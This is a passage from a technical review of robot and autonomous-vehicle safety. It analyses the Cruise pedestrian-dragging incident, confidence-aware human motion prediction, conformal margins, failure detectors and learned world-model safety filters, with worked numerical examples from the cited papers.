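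Zoox considers the risk absent at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. A second system that doesn't depend on tracking the person is a good idea, but in this case the robotaxi moved even after the scooter hit it. The filing doesn't say whether the system detected the impact. The scooter may have been too light to trigger it, or the alert may not have stopped the vehicle from moving.

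Both robotaxis assumed no one was there because they had detected no one. This assumption is usually harmless on open road, where the sensors have a clear view, but it is unreliable close to the car and near the ground.

### Checking the facts before moving

Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. Cruise's software did not check this separately. The faulty lidar track that led it to classify the collision as a side impact also placed the pedestrian out of the car's way, so the same error caused both the decision to pull over and the false assumption that it was safe.

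A fallback therefore needs its own check of the facts it assumes, based on evidence that wasn't used to select it. A simple rule would be to stay still if the software last tracked a person within a few meters and no sensor has since found that person farther away. In San Francisco, the last detection came about 2.1 seconds before the car moved off, and even someone running at 3 m/s would have covered only about 6 m in that time. Koopman similarly proposes that a vehicle should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who may be under it, is unambiguous.

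The car should also keep checking after it starts moving. Its front wheel spun two seconds into the maneuver, and the car took another five seconds to stop. A wheel that spins at low speed on a dry street soon after a collision is a reason to stop immediately.

If the evidence stays unclear, the car can wait for a person to review it. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. One assistant later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood".

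### Would staying put cause other crashes?

Robotaxi companies have good reason to avoid leaving cars stopped in the road. According to Smart Cities Dive, Cruise had drawn complaints about stranded vehicles almost from the start of service in 2022, and also about interference with emergency vehicles. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) suspects this criticism may have led Cruise to program the immediate pull-over, though the published reports don't confirm it. Stopping can also directly cause a collision, as in 2022, when a Cruise car made an emergency stop in the path of oncoming traffic.

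The software already separated vehicles from everything else, so a stricter rule about staying put after contact could apply only where a person might be involved. The objection would be strong if the rule covered every contact, because most minor collisions are between vehicles, and two dented cars in a fast lane should move out of it.

Whether the car should move then depends on two probabilities: that someone is under or against it, and that another vehicle hits it while it waits. If dragging a person is ten times as bad as being hit from behind, moving is better only if the second probability is more than ten times the first. With a 1% chance that someone is there, the chance of being hit would have to exceed 10%. That isn't plausible for a car waiting half a minute with its hazard lights flashing on a lit street with a 25 mph limit. It might be on a freeway at night, although people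 on foot are much rarer there.

The rule would also cause false alarms. A car that treats every unidentified object as a person would block a lane after running over a cardboard box, and if this happened daily across a large fleet, the complaints would return. Remote staff could clear most of these cases quickly from the camera images if enough staff were on duty.

On October 2, moving the robotaxi was risky and had no benefit, because the Nissan had stopped in the other lane and the robotaxi was already in the lane where its maneuver was supposed to end.

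## Robots that track how well they are predicting people

The Cruise car had several signs that it had misread the collision, but its software never checked its conclusion against them. A robot can make that kind of check continuously. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) programmed a small drone to do this in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. The drone predicted where a walking person would go, compared each new step with the prediction, and updated its estimate of how reliable its next prediction would be.

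### One number for confidence in a model

The drone's model assumes that a person walks to a known goal by the shortest route. It gives each possible step a value:

value = −(length of the step) − (distance left to the goal after the step)

It then converts the values into probabilities:

P(step) = exp(β × value of the step) / Σ exp(β × value of each possible step)

The parameter β sets how strongly the model favors efficient steps. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and when β is large, almost all the probability goes to the most efficient ones.

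Suppose a person is 4 m from the goal and takes 1 m steps. A step straight ahead has a value of −1 − 3 = −4, and a step to the side has a value of −1 − 4.12 = −5.12. The straight step is 6% more likely than the sidestep when β = 0.05, and about 75,000 times as likely when β = 10.

β is usually called the rationality coefficient, because a low value describes someone who chooses steps almost at random. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the drone's confidence in its model, because a person who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly and looks irrational only to a drone that doesn't know about the spill. A drone with β fixed at 10 is overconfident whenever the model leaves out something that matters to the person.

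### How confidence falls and recovers

After each step, the software updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule:

new belief in β = P(observed step, given β) × old belief in β / (the same product summed over all values of β)

The drone uses about ten values of β, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the software starts with 90% confidence that the model fits. The person then makes a sidestep that has a probability of 0.01 if the model fits and 0.2 if it doesn't. The new confidence is

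(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.009 / 0.029 = 31%

A second sidestep lowers it to 2%.

Confidence recovers more slowly. If an ordinary step has a probability of 0.5 when the model fits and 0.2 when it doesn't, the robot's confidence in the model rises back above 50% only after the person takes five such steps.

A long run of ordinary steps causes the opposite problem. Ten of them would raise confidence from the initial 90% to 99.999%, and it would then take four sidesteps, instead of one, to bring it below 50%. A Kalman filter can similarly come to give correct readings too little weight. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the belief slightly back toward an even spread after each step, so that older observations count for less. If each move covers 5% of the distance to an even spread, confidence levels off at about 96% during ordinary walking. One sidestep then cuts it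 to 54%, and a second cuts it to 6%.

### How the drone keeps its distance

The software projects the person's position forward under each value of β and averages the results, weighting each by the probability it currently assigns to that value. The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. A collision here means the drone is inside a 30 cm square centered on the person, enlarged by a margin for how far the drone might stray from its planned path.

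For example, the chance of a collision 1 m to the side of the expected route might be 0.1% if the model fits and 5% if it doesn't.

| | Confidence in the model | Chance of a collision at the spot | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sidesteps | 90% | 0.6% | Yes |
| After one | 31% | 3.5% | No |
| After two | 2% | 4.9% | No |

The drone now has to fly farther out. Well away from the expected route, only the looser prediction gives any chance of a collision. At 90% confidence, the drone may fly there wherever that prediction puts the chance below 10%. At 2% confidence, the chance has to be below about 1%, which rules out a much wider area.

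The planner applies the limit to each moment separately. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of five moments passes, although its total risk could be from 0.9% to 4.5%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

### What the tests showed

Sixteen people each walked through three set-ups while a motion-capture system recorded them, which gave 48 walks. The researchers then simulated a drone crossing the same space as each recording played back. They compared the drone that updated β with one that kept β fixed at 0.05 and another that kept it fixed at 10.

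- When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew, all three drones did about equally well on distance and travel time.
- When people had to avoid a coffee spill the drone didn't know about, the updating drone almost always kept a safe distance. Both fixed drones came closer to the person and also took longer to arrive.
- When people visited two known goals and then returned to the start, which the drone didn't know was a goal, all three kept similar distances. The updating drone was several seconds faster.

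The drone with β = 0.05 came too close in the second set-up, even though constant doubt about its predictions should have made it cautious. This is probably because a low β predicts aimless steps, which largely cancel out. Four half-meter steps in random directions typically leave a walker about 1 m from the start, but a person heading somewhere covers 2 m and walks out of the predicted region. The corridor simulations by Serfling and colleagues also showed that overstating uncertainty is not a safe default.

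The team also flew a real drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, around a walking person, but only as a demonstration. The measured results come from simulations that each used a recording of just one person, who could not react to the drone.

### From one walker to traffic and small groups

The same idea works with a neural network as the predictor. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a simulated car crossing a junction at 21 m/s (47 mph) with the right of way. Another car starts to enter the junction early, while the cars around it stay behind their stop line. The network had used those neighbors as a clue and predicted that this car would stay too. (In Las Vegas, Zoox's software made the reverse error about a creeping car.)

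With confidence tracking, the software stopped relying on the forecast as soon as the other car moved, and it detected a possible collision 47.8 m before the stop line. Without tracking, it detected the collision 5.83 m before the line, and the car crashed despite braking as hard as it could. Stopping within 47.8 m takes moderate braking of 4.6 m/s², while stopping within 5.83 m would take 38 m/s², several times what tires can provide.

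Predicting groups of people is harder because the software has to repeat the calculation for each person. Earlier versions of the method handled at most two people and needed a slow robot. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran it on a graphics processor, using 8,192 simulated walkers to represent each person's possible futures. Their software could update its forecast for one person about 125 times a second. With five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 m, it updated 11 times a second while a wheeled robot drove among them at an average of 0.7 m/s.

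At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. That frees up space, but it also makes the forecast more confident about people who may be about to start moving. The researchers still observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behavior. People also changed course in response to the robot, a reaction the model doesn't include.

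### When the surprise comes too late

A robot that learns from its prediction errors can't react until it has made one. A person might walk at 1 m/s along a line that passes 1 m from the drone, then turn toward it at the closest point. Every step until then fits the model, so the drone's confidence in its predictions is highest just before the turn. After turning, the person would reach the drone in one second. In the first experiments the drone's planned speed was at most 0.25 m/s, so it could move at most 25 cm in that time.

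Faster updates would hardly have helped, because there was no earlier error to detect. To be safe here, the drone would have had to keep away from places the person could reach, even places it thought the person was unlikely to go.

### Planning for everything a person could do

Worst-case planning keeps the robot clear of every place people could physically get to, regardless of what they are likely to do. The industrial standard ISO 13855, for example, assumes that a person can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction.

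These regions grow quickly. After two seconds, a person moving at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 4 m. That circle covers 50 m², almost the area of the whole room in the experiment by Lu and colleagues (52 m²). With several people in the room, a planner may find no acceptable path, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. According to *TASC* (2026), which presents a navigation method for service robots, the problem arises in dense crowds when a planner doesn't model how people make room for the robot.

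Assuming that people will cooperate is a risky way to fix this. A well-known method called ORCA assumes that each party does half the work of avoiding the other. As *TASC* points out, real pedestrians don't reliably do their half, and ORCA fails when they don't. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot instead joins a stream of pedestrians, and in tests it froze less often than robots using any of the four methods it was compared with. The tests also showed the risk of counting on cooperation. Robots that had learned to navigate by trial and error had more collisions when the simulated pedestrians replayed recorded walks and couldn't react.

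A planner can also assume something milder than the physical worst case, such as a limit on how sharply people turn. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that such a method succeeded more often than the alternatives tested, without long detours. The method can still fail when people turn more sharply than the limit, when several people together block every escape route, or when people are detected too late. The simulated robot received data only on pedestrians within 3.3 m. A person walking at 1.4 m/s and a robot moving toward them at 1 m/s close that distance in about 1.4 seconds.

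Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) offer a more promising compromise in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*. Their simulated car plans around the most likely forecast, but only along paths from which it could still avoid a collision in the worst case, including one with road users hidden behind a truck. The car therefore doesn't have to drive as if the worst case were happening, and it prepares before a forecast turns out wrong. The guarantee assumes that the car detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users obey the rules, so it might not have covered Herzberg's crossing in Tempe, which was away from a crosswalk.

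### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin around each prediction, gives much smaller regions than worst-case planning. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) compared the two for a robot arm working near a person in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. Their software predicts the positions of 13 of the person's joints from camera images and puts a conformal margin around each.

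| Method | Median volume of the region | Joint positions outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (2 m/s in any direction) | 0.686 m³ | 5 in a million |
| Conformal margin | 0.090 m³ | 160 in a million |
| The network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 6,800 in a million |

The target for the last two rows was 100 in a million. The network's own figures were therefore badly overconfident, with 68 times as many misses as they implied. Calibration removed most of that error. Compared with the worst case, the conformal regions were 7.6 times smaller but missed about 30 times as often. (Even the worst case has a limit. Thumm and colleagues removed test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 m/s.)

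The conformal predictions still missed more often than the target rate, perhaps because the calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another. The guarantee assumes new cases resemble the calibration cases. Thumm and colleagues therefore added a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and uses earlier predictions in their place. In this test it removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures, so nearly all the failures came from inputs the monitor accepted as familiar.

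The assumption is even less likely to hold in crowds. *CoCoNav* (2026) notes that errors in predicting pedestrians change with the scene around them, and it recalibrates the margin while the robot moves. A simple version widens the margin by 9 cm after every miss and narrows it by 1 cm after every success. The margin then stays steady on average only when 10% of predictions miss, whatever the crowd is doing. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) also adapts the margin's shape, because errors may be larger in one direction than another. It tests this method on crossing and merging streams of people and on changed walking speeds. As with the β method, these margins widen only after the predictor has made errors.

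The robot's own caution can also invalidate a margin, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues described for cars and pedestrians. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect in simulations of vehicles that react to one another. They calibrated margins on interactions between vehicles that used none, then switched the margins on. When three vehicles all used margins, 40.4% of positions fell outside them, against a target of 10%. When only one of two vehicles used margins, the margins were wider than needed. Only 0.3% of positions fell outside them, against a target of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes deadlocked.

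Binny and Dixit then repeated the cycle of driving, retraining the predictor and recalibrating. After four rounds, misses in the three-vehicle case fell to 7.1%, and the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 88.5% to 97%. These results come from simulated vehicles with known controllers, and people may keep adapting to a robot for longer than four rounds.

### Which errors should raise an alarm

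All these methods measure how far a person or vehicle departs from a forecast. This is a poor basis for an alarm because two errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a car that the software predicts will stay in its lane. The robot car must react if the other car turns into its lane, but if the other car turns away by the same amount, the road is clearer than before even though the forecast is just as wrong.

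Their detector therefore compares how bad outcomes are for the car instead of comparing positions. The planner already samples many possible futures and scores how bad each would be, for example by how close the car would come to a collision. Once the moment arrives, the detector scores what actually happened and raises an alarm if it is worse than nearly all the predicted futures. Suppose there are 59 sampled futures, and the alarm goes off only if the actual score is at least as high as every one of theirs. If the actual score is not among the worst 5% that the predictor allowed for, a false alarm requires all 59 samples to fall in the other 95%. The chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

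Farid and colleagues tested several detectors on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving. They inspected the stretches visually and judged that 3.5% contained a harmful prediction error. The last column below is calculated from that share and the two error rates.

| Basis for the alarm | False alarms | Harmful errors missed | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the plan | 8.4% | 7.9% | 28% |
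| Worst-case collision possible | 23.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Improbable movement | 45.9% | 24.5% | 6% |

The cost-based detector is clearly the best of the three, but harmful errors are so rare that almost three-quarters of its alarms would still be false. An alarm that is wrong this often is tolerable only if it triggers a mild response, as with the label changes in Tempe.

The drone with the adjustable β also responds to improbable movement in any direction, but its response is mild. It widens the predicted region and changes course only if the region reaches its path, so a harmless surprise usually doesn't affect its flight.

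A weakness of the cost-based detector is that it relies on the predictor to determine which costs are normal. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) tested it on 96 simulated driving scenes in which the other cars behaved differently from those in the predictor's training data, and it flagged every scene. They suggest that the predicted costs were so far off that every actual cost looked abnormal.

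Their alternative is regret, which compares the robot's action with the best one it could have taken had it known what people would do:

regret = reward of the best action in hindsight − reward of the action taken

In the lecture slides *System-Level Anomalies*, Bajcsy explains regret by contrasting it with forecast error. If the other car turns away and the robot would have driven on anyway, regret is zero, however wrong the forecast was.

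Raw rewards are hard to compare between situations. In one of the 96 scenes, the robot car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would accelerate, and it crashed while changing lanes. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic. The two scenes had almost equal regret, the reward lost compared with the best action in hindsight, at 11.4 and 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues replace each reward with the probability that the planner would have chosen that action if it had known how the others would move. Measured this way, the regret is 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve.

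The 20 worst scenes by regret and the 20 worst by average position error overlapped by only 35%. In one scene with a large position error, the predictor kept wrongly forecasting that a distant car would change lanes, which did not affect the robot. In a test with a small wheeled robot crossing a person's path, regret was 0.307 when a wrong forecast brought the robot unexpectedly close to the person, 0.053 when a wrong forecast didn't matter, and 0.078 when the forecast was right.

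Regret can be calculated only afterward, from accurate records of what everyone did, so a robot can't use it to stop in time, but it is useful for choosing which scenes the predictor should learn from next. Nakamura and colleagues retrained their predictor on different sets of scenes and measured the collision penalty in difficult scenes they had held back. Retraining on the 20 scenes with the highest regret cut the penalty from 10.8 to 3.8, while 20 random scenes cut it only to 7.2. Training on all 76 available scenes cut it to 1.2. The held-back set had only three difficult scenes, so the exact figures could easily change with more data.

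## Safety filters built on learned world models that can be wrong

The drone that updated β checked its predictions of a person's movements. Robots also have to predict the effects of their own actions, for example whether a tower of blocks will stay up when the gripper pulls one out. Engineers can rarely write equations for this, so they train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next if it takes a given action. A safety filter uses these predictions to block dangerous actions. If the world model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action is harmless, the filter does not block it.

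### How the filter decides

In most of these filters, an encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state, which is a much shorter list of numbers. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The software feeds each prediction back in as the next input to produce a long sequence of future states without moving the robot. Researchers call such sequences "imagined."

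*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter of this kind, which later papers call LatentSafe. It has three learned parts:

- A classifier gives each latent state a margin, which is negative if the robot has already failed, for instance by knocking over a vase.
- A value function estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach from a state if it does everything it can to stay safe.
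- A backup policy picks the actions that keep this lowest margin as high as possible.

The value of a state follows from a rule that looks one step ahead:

value = the smaller of (the state's own margin) and (the value of the best state reachable from it)

Suppose an arm is moving fast toward a vase. It has touched nothing yet, so the margin is 0.6. But the arm can't stop in time, so even the best action leads to a margin of 0.3 and then −0.2. The value of the present state is therefore −0.2, which lets the filter detect the danger before the vase falls.

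Before each action, the filter predicts the state the action would lead to and computes that state's value. If the value is above a threshold, the ordinary controller (the task policy) keeps control of the robot. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

This works well when the world model is good. LatentSafe was tested on a simulated driving task from 250 starting points where an ideal controller could keep the car safe. It succeeded from 240 of them using only images, and a version given the car's exact state succeeded from 246.

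### How a false prediction gets past it

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car must stay out of two areas, but the training data contain no drives into one of them. When the world model simulates a drive into that area, the next predicted image shows the car in a safe place elsewhere, as if it had teleported. Every state in the predicted sequence looks safe, so the filter allows the action.

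The value rule uses the best reachable state, so it favors actions that the model overrates, as a planner does when it compares forecast paths. Suppose ten actions are available and all lead to a value of −0.5, but the world model wrongly predicts +0.4 for one. The rule then gives the present state a positive value, so the alarm may not sound. The backup policy learns from the same predictions, so it will tend to choose that action and may fail too.

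### UNISafe, which avoids unfamiliar states

The filter that Seo and colleagues built, UNISafe, treats a prediction as dangerous if an ensemble disagrees about it. Several networks each predict the next latent state as a bell curve, and the software computes

disagreement = spread of all the curves combined − average spread of the individual curves

where "spread" is a form of entropy. The subtraction removes the chance in the world itself. If two curves of equal width have the same center, the disagreement is zero, however wide they are. If their centers are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.38.

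Seo and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, treating each whole recording, rather than each step, as one case. They then give any state above the threshold a negative margin, as if the robot had already failed there, and retrain the value function and backup policy. The new filter intervenes while the robot can still avoid the unfamiliar state.

In one driving test, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The filter still recognized 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognized from 95% to 43%.

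A harder test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without the subtraction | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

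UNISafe halved the arm's failures compared with using no filter, and the arm also completed more tasks. Without the subtraction (last row), the filter also avoids ordinary randomness, which prevents few additional failures and leaves more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 command sequences that had toppled the tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

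The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. The ensemble is separate from the world model, so it may not reflect that model's real uncertainty, and a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

### Imagined sequences that drift back to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks a world model's error over a long imagined sequence. It used the type of model at the core of Dreamer, a widely used learning system that UNISafe also builds on.

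They trained it on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. For each task they did five training runs, each with an ensemble of five networks. From every run they took ten starting states where the networks disagreed little and ten where they disagreed a lot. They used the model to predict 50 steps ahead from each state, ten times. Then they carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

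| Starting state | Ensemble disagreement | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stays low | Grows |
| Unfamiliar | Starts high, then quickly falls to the familiar level | Grows |

After a few steps, the ensemble indicated the same low uncertainty in both cases, while the predictions moved further from the simulator's results.

Berger and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the model pulls imagined sequences toward states that were common in training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose familiar states lie near 0 on some scale and a robot stays at 8. The model halves the distance to 0 at each step, so it predicts 4, 2 and 1, and its error rises from 4 to 6 to 7. If the ensemble's disagreement is a tenth of the predicted state's distance from 0, it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 over the same steps. The networks agree because the predicted state is close to those common in training,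 even though the robot is still at 8.

By contrast, a model that worked directly with body positions made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar start in a similar cheetah task, and its ensemble members disagreed strongly.

The drift also made the imagined sequences systematically overestimate the reward the robot would earn, probably because a trained robot's familiar states are mostly ones where it is doing well. Something similar could happen with UNISafe's Jenga data. 630 of the 720 recordings contain no collapse, so a sequence that drifts back to familiar states will usually drift back to a standing tower.

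This hurts UNISafe less than it might seem for unfamiliar starts, because the value rule keeps the worst moment of a sequence. If the disagreement exceeds the threshold on the first step, the sequence counts as a failure even if the disagreement then falls. The first row of the table shows a more serious problem, in which error builds up from a familiar start and the ensemble never reacts. However, Berger and colleagues didn't test a safety filter. Their evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and they describe it as observations rather than definitive findings.

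*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a related failure in the driving simulator CARLA. Information about obstacles faded from the imagined sequences, and the car avoided no obstacles unless the simulator gave it their coordinates. Ensemble disagreement detected this loss barely better than guessing, scoring 0.52 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Measuring the error instead

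The model in the *Biased Dreams* experiments did stay accurate when it received a new image at every step. Its errors remained small from familiar starting points and shrank from unfamiliar ones. A working robot receives new images constantly, so it can compare each prediction with what its cameras then show.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a filter that makes this comparison. At each step it does the following:

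1. Encode the new images into an observed latent state, and measure its distance from the state predicted one step earlier. This is the observed error.
2. Update a margin based on the errors so far.
3. Predict the next state for the action that the task policy proposes.
4. Search all the latent states within the margin around that prediction for the one with the lowest value. This lowest value is the pessimistic score.
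5. Hand control to the backup policy if the pessimistic score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the world model predicts a state with a value of 0.35, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.1 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With a margin of 0.5, the pessimistic score is 0.30 and the task policy continues. With a margin of 2, the same prediction has a pessimistic score of 0.15 and the backup policy takes over.

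The margin comes from adaptive conformal inference. Like the crowd-navigation margins that widen after a miss and narrow after a success, it adjusts while the robot moves, in this case by changing a level, α, after every step:

new α = old α + 0.05 × (0.2 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the observed error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. The target miss rate is 0.2, so one prediction in five may fall outside the margin, and the step size is 0.05. A miss therefore lowers α by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when 20% of predictions miss.

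The margin is roughly the past error that a share 1 − α of all past errors stay below, so a lower α gives a wider margin:

| Since α was last at its target | α | Share of past errors within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 80% |
| One miss | 0.16 | 84% |
| Three misses in a row | 0.08 | 92% |
| Five misses in a row | 0 | All; the margin jumps to its upper limit |

Cao and Bansal's real robot chose an action 15 times a second, so five misses take a third of a second. Returning from 0 to 0.20 takes 20 hits, or 1.3 seconds.

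Without an upper limit, the search in step 4 would include latent states that don't correspond to anything physically possible. Cao and Bansal set the limit from the errors in separate calibration recordings. The filter also starts each run at this limit, because it has no errors from that run yet.

Adaptive conformal inference has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of errors, even when conditions change abruptly. With these settings, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, which is 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 steps but 17 points over 100. Capping the margin weakens the guarantee further. With the settings for the real robot, the theorem allows up to 62% misses in a run of 100 steps, and it guarantees even that bound in only 75% of runs. The guarantee also covers only prediction errors, so a robot can have an accident on a step that doesn't count as a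 miss.

### The slippery car

In a simulation where a car must steer around obstacles, Cao and Bansal trained the car's world model on 1,500 drives. They then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.

For example, the model might expect the car to move 5 cm per step when it actually moves 7.5 cm in the slippery area. Every network in an ensemble trained on the old drives will predict about 5 cm, so the networks will agree while all being wrong by about 2.5 cm. Consistent with this, UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed when the car entered the slippery area, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across the whole map, the scores inside and outside the area looked the same.

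Another filter adjusted its threshold by checking whether its value estimates were consistent from one step to the next. The car also crashed with this filter. The value function was learned from the wrong world model, so its estimates could be consistent with each other and still be wrong about the car.

The observed error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area. The margin widened, the pessimistic score fell, and the backup policy steered the car away in time. All the filters had access to the same images, and the car still had room to turn, so the outcome depended on whether the software compared its predictions with those images. This single illustrated case doesn't measure how often each filter would fail.

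### The simulated arm, and the price in unfinished tasks

To compare the filters, Cao and Bansal had a simulated arm pick up a globe and place it on a shelf without toppling a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 recordings, of which 1,286 ended in failure. They tested the filters first with the model's natural errors, then after making the model worse, either by changing its time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05 seconds, or by giving it images up to four steps old.

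With natural errors only, their filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. With the added errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe, though UNISafe had the fewest.

UNISafe achieved this but left many tasks unfinished. Its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, so the backup policy kept taking over and the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the ensemble's predictions disagree more often in this task because the images, movements and contacts are more varied than in the driving task. Their own filter also left more tasks unfinished once they added errors. Its backup policy pulls the arm back to safety, but then the task policy has to resume from a position it never encountered in training.

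They argue that an unfinished task is better than a failure because the robot can try again, whereas a failure is irreversible. This is convincing for a robot arm next to a vase, and by the same argument UNISafe was the safest choice in the altered simulation. It is less convincing for a robot that can't wait safely, such as a lander burning fuel or a car in a fast lane.

The comparison may be biased, because Cao and Bansal trained the rival filters themselves and used the same threshold for all of them. UNISafe left only 8% of attempts unfinished in the block task that Seo and colleagues designed, so a different calibration might have reduced the stalling in this comparison too.

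### 480 runs on a real arm

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. A run failed if the tomato landed outside the can. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed command sequences for each of three conditions, then replayed all 120 with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. A good filter prevents the failures without interfering with the successful runs.

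| Condition | Result for the failed sequences |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | All four filters prevented many failures |
| The arm suddenly jerks the tomato out of the pan | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe prevented many; the other two prevented few |
| The images are ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter still prevented many; the best of the others prevented half as many |

The jerking movement was unlike anything in the training data, so the predictions of UNISafe's ensemble diverged and the filter reacted correctly. Old images are harder for UNISafe because an image from two-thirds of a second ago looks normal, and the networks make similar predictions from it. But those predictions don't match the images that arrive, so the observed error stayed high throughout the run.

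In that third condition, the fault was in the observations. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious whenever prediction and observation disagree, so it doesn't have to identify which is wrong. The Hakuto-R lander's software instead rejected the sensor's reading.

The samples are so small that each prevented failure changes the result by 5 percentage points. Replaying fixed commands also hides UNISafe's main weakness, which is stalling. The robot stalled in simulation, but it can't when it keeps following a recording.

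Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and does not formally guarantee safety. Like the drone's β, the margin responds only after a wrong prediction, and it can take five misses in a row to widen fully. They also note that the theorem assumes new runs resemble the calibration recordings. This may no longer hold once the filter intervenes, if those recordings contain no recovery movements. The search for the worst state more than doubles the computing time, from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, though the robot had 67 available.

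### When the observed state is wrong

The observed error is the distance between two latent states, and both depend on the encoder. In Cao and Bansal's system, the encoder receives the predicted state as well as the new images, so the observation isn't fully independent of the prediction. An encoder that relied too much on the predicted state would make the error look small.

A world model's latent state can also leave out the danger altogether. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze containing a block that was clearly visible in the camera images. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The world model's encoder gave almost identical latent states for the two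 scenes in each pair. A filter based on those states made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs.

The encoder had learned to keep whatever helps predict the next latent state, and it can do that without keeping information about an obstacle. Wang and colleagues note more generally that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that matters for safety.

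Cao and Bansal's filter would probably miss the block too. Neither the predicted state nor the observed state would contain the block, so the two would match until the ball hit it. Mootz and colleagues prove that if two situations share the same latent state, no filter or error monitor that uses only that state and the action can distinguish them.

They compared three ways of building the filter, each with a threshold that lets through about 2% of all dangerous actions:

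| Encoder that supplies the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Dangerous pushes toward the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels added to its training | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target on average, but the first accepted 15% of the dangerous pushes that involved the block. It offset these by accepting fewer dangerous pushes near the walls, where it could detect the danger. The filter with a separate encoder reached as many goals as the planner with no filter, and cut the share of runs that ended against the block from 11% to 1%. However, it let the ball hit a wall in 6% of runs, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters. The experiment covers one maze and one world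 model, but a second encoder trained separately from the first is a sensible precaution.

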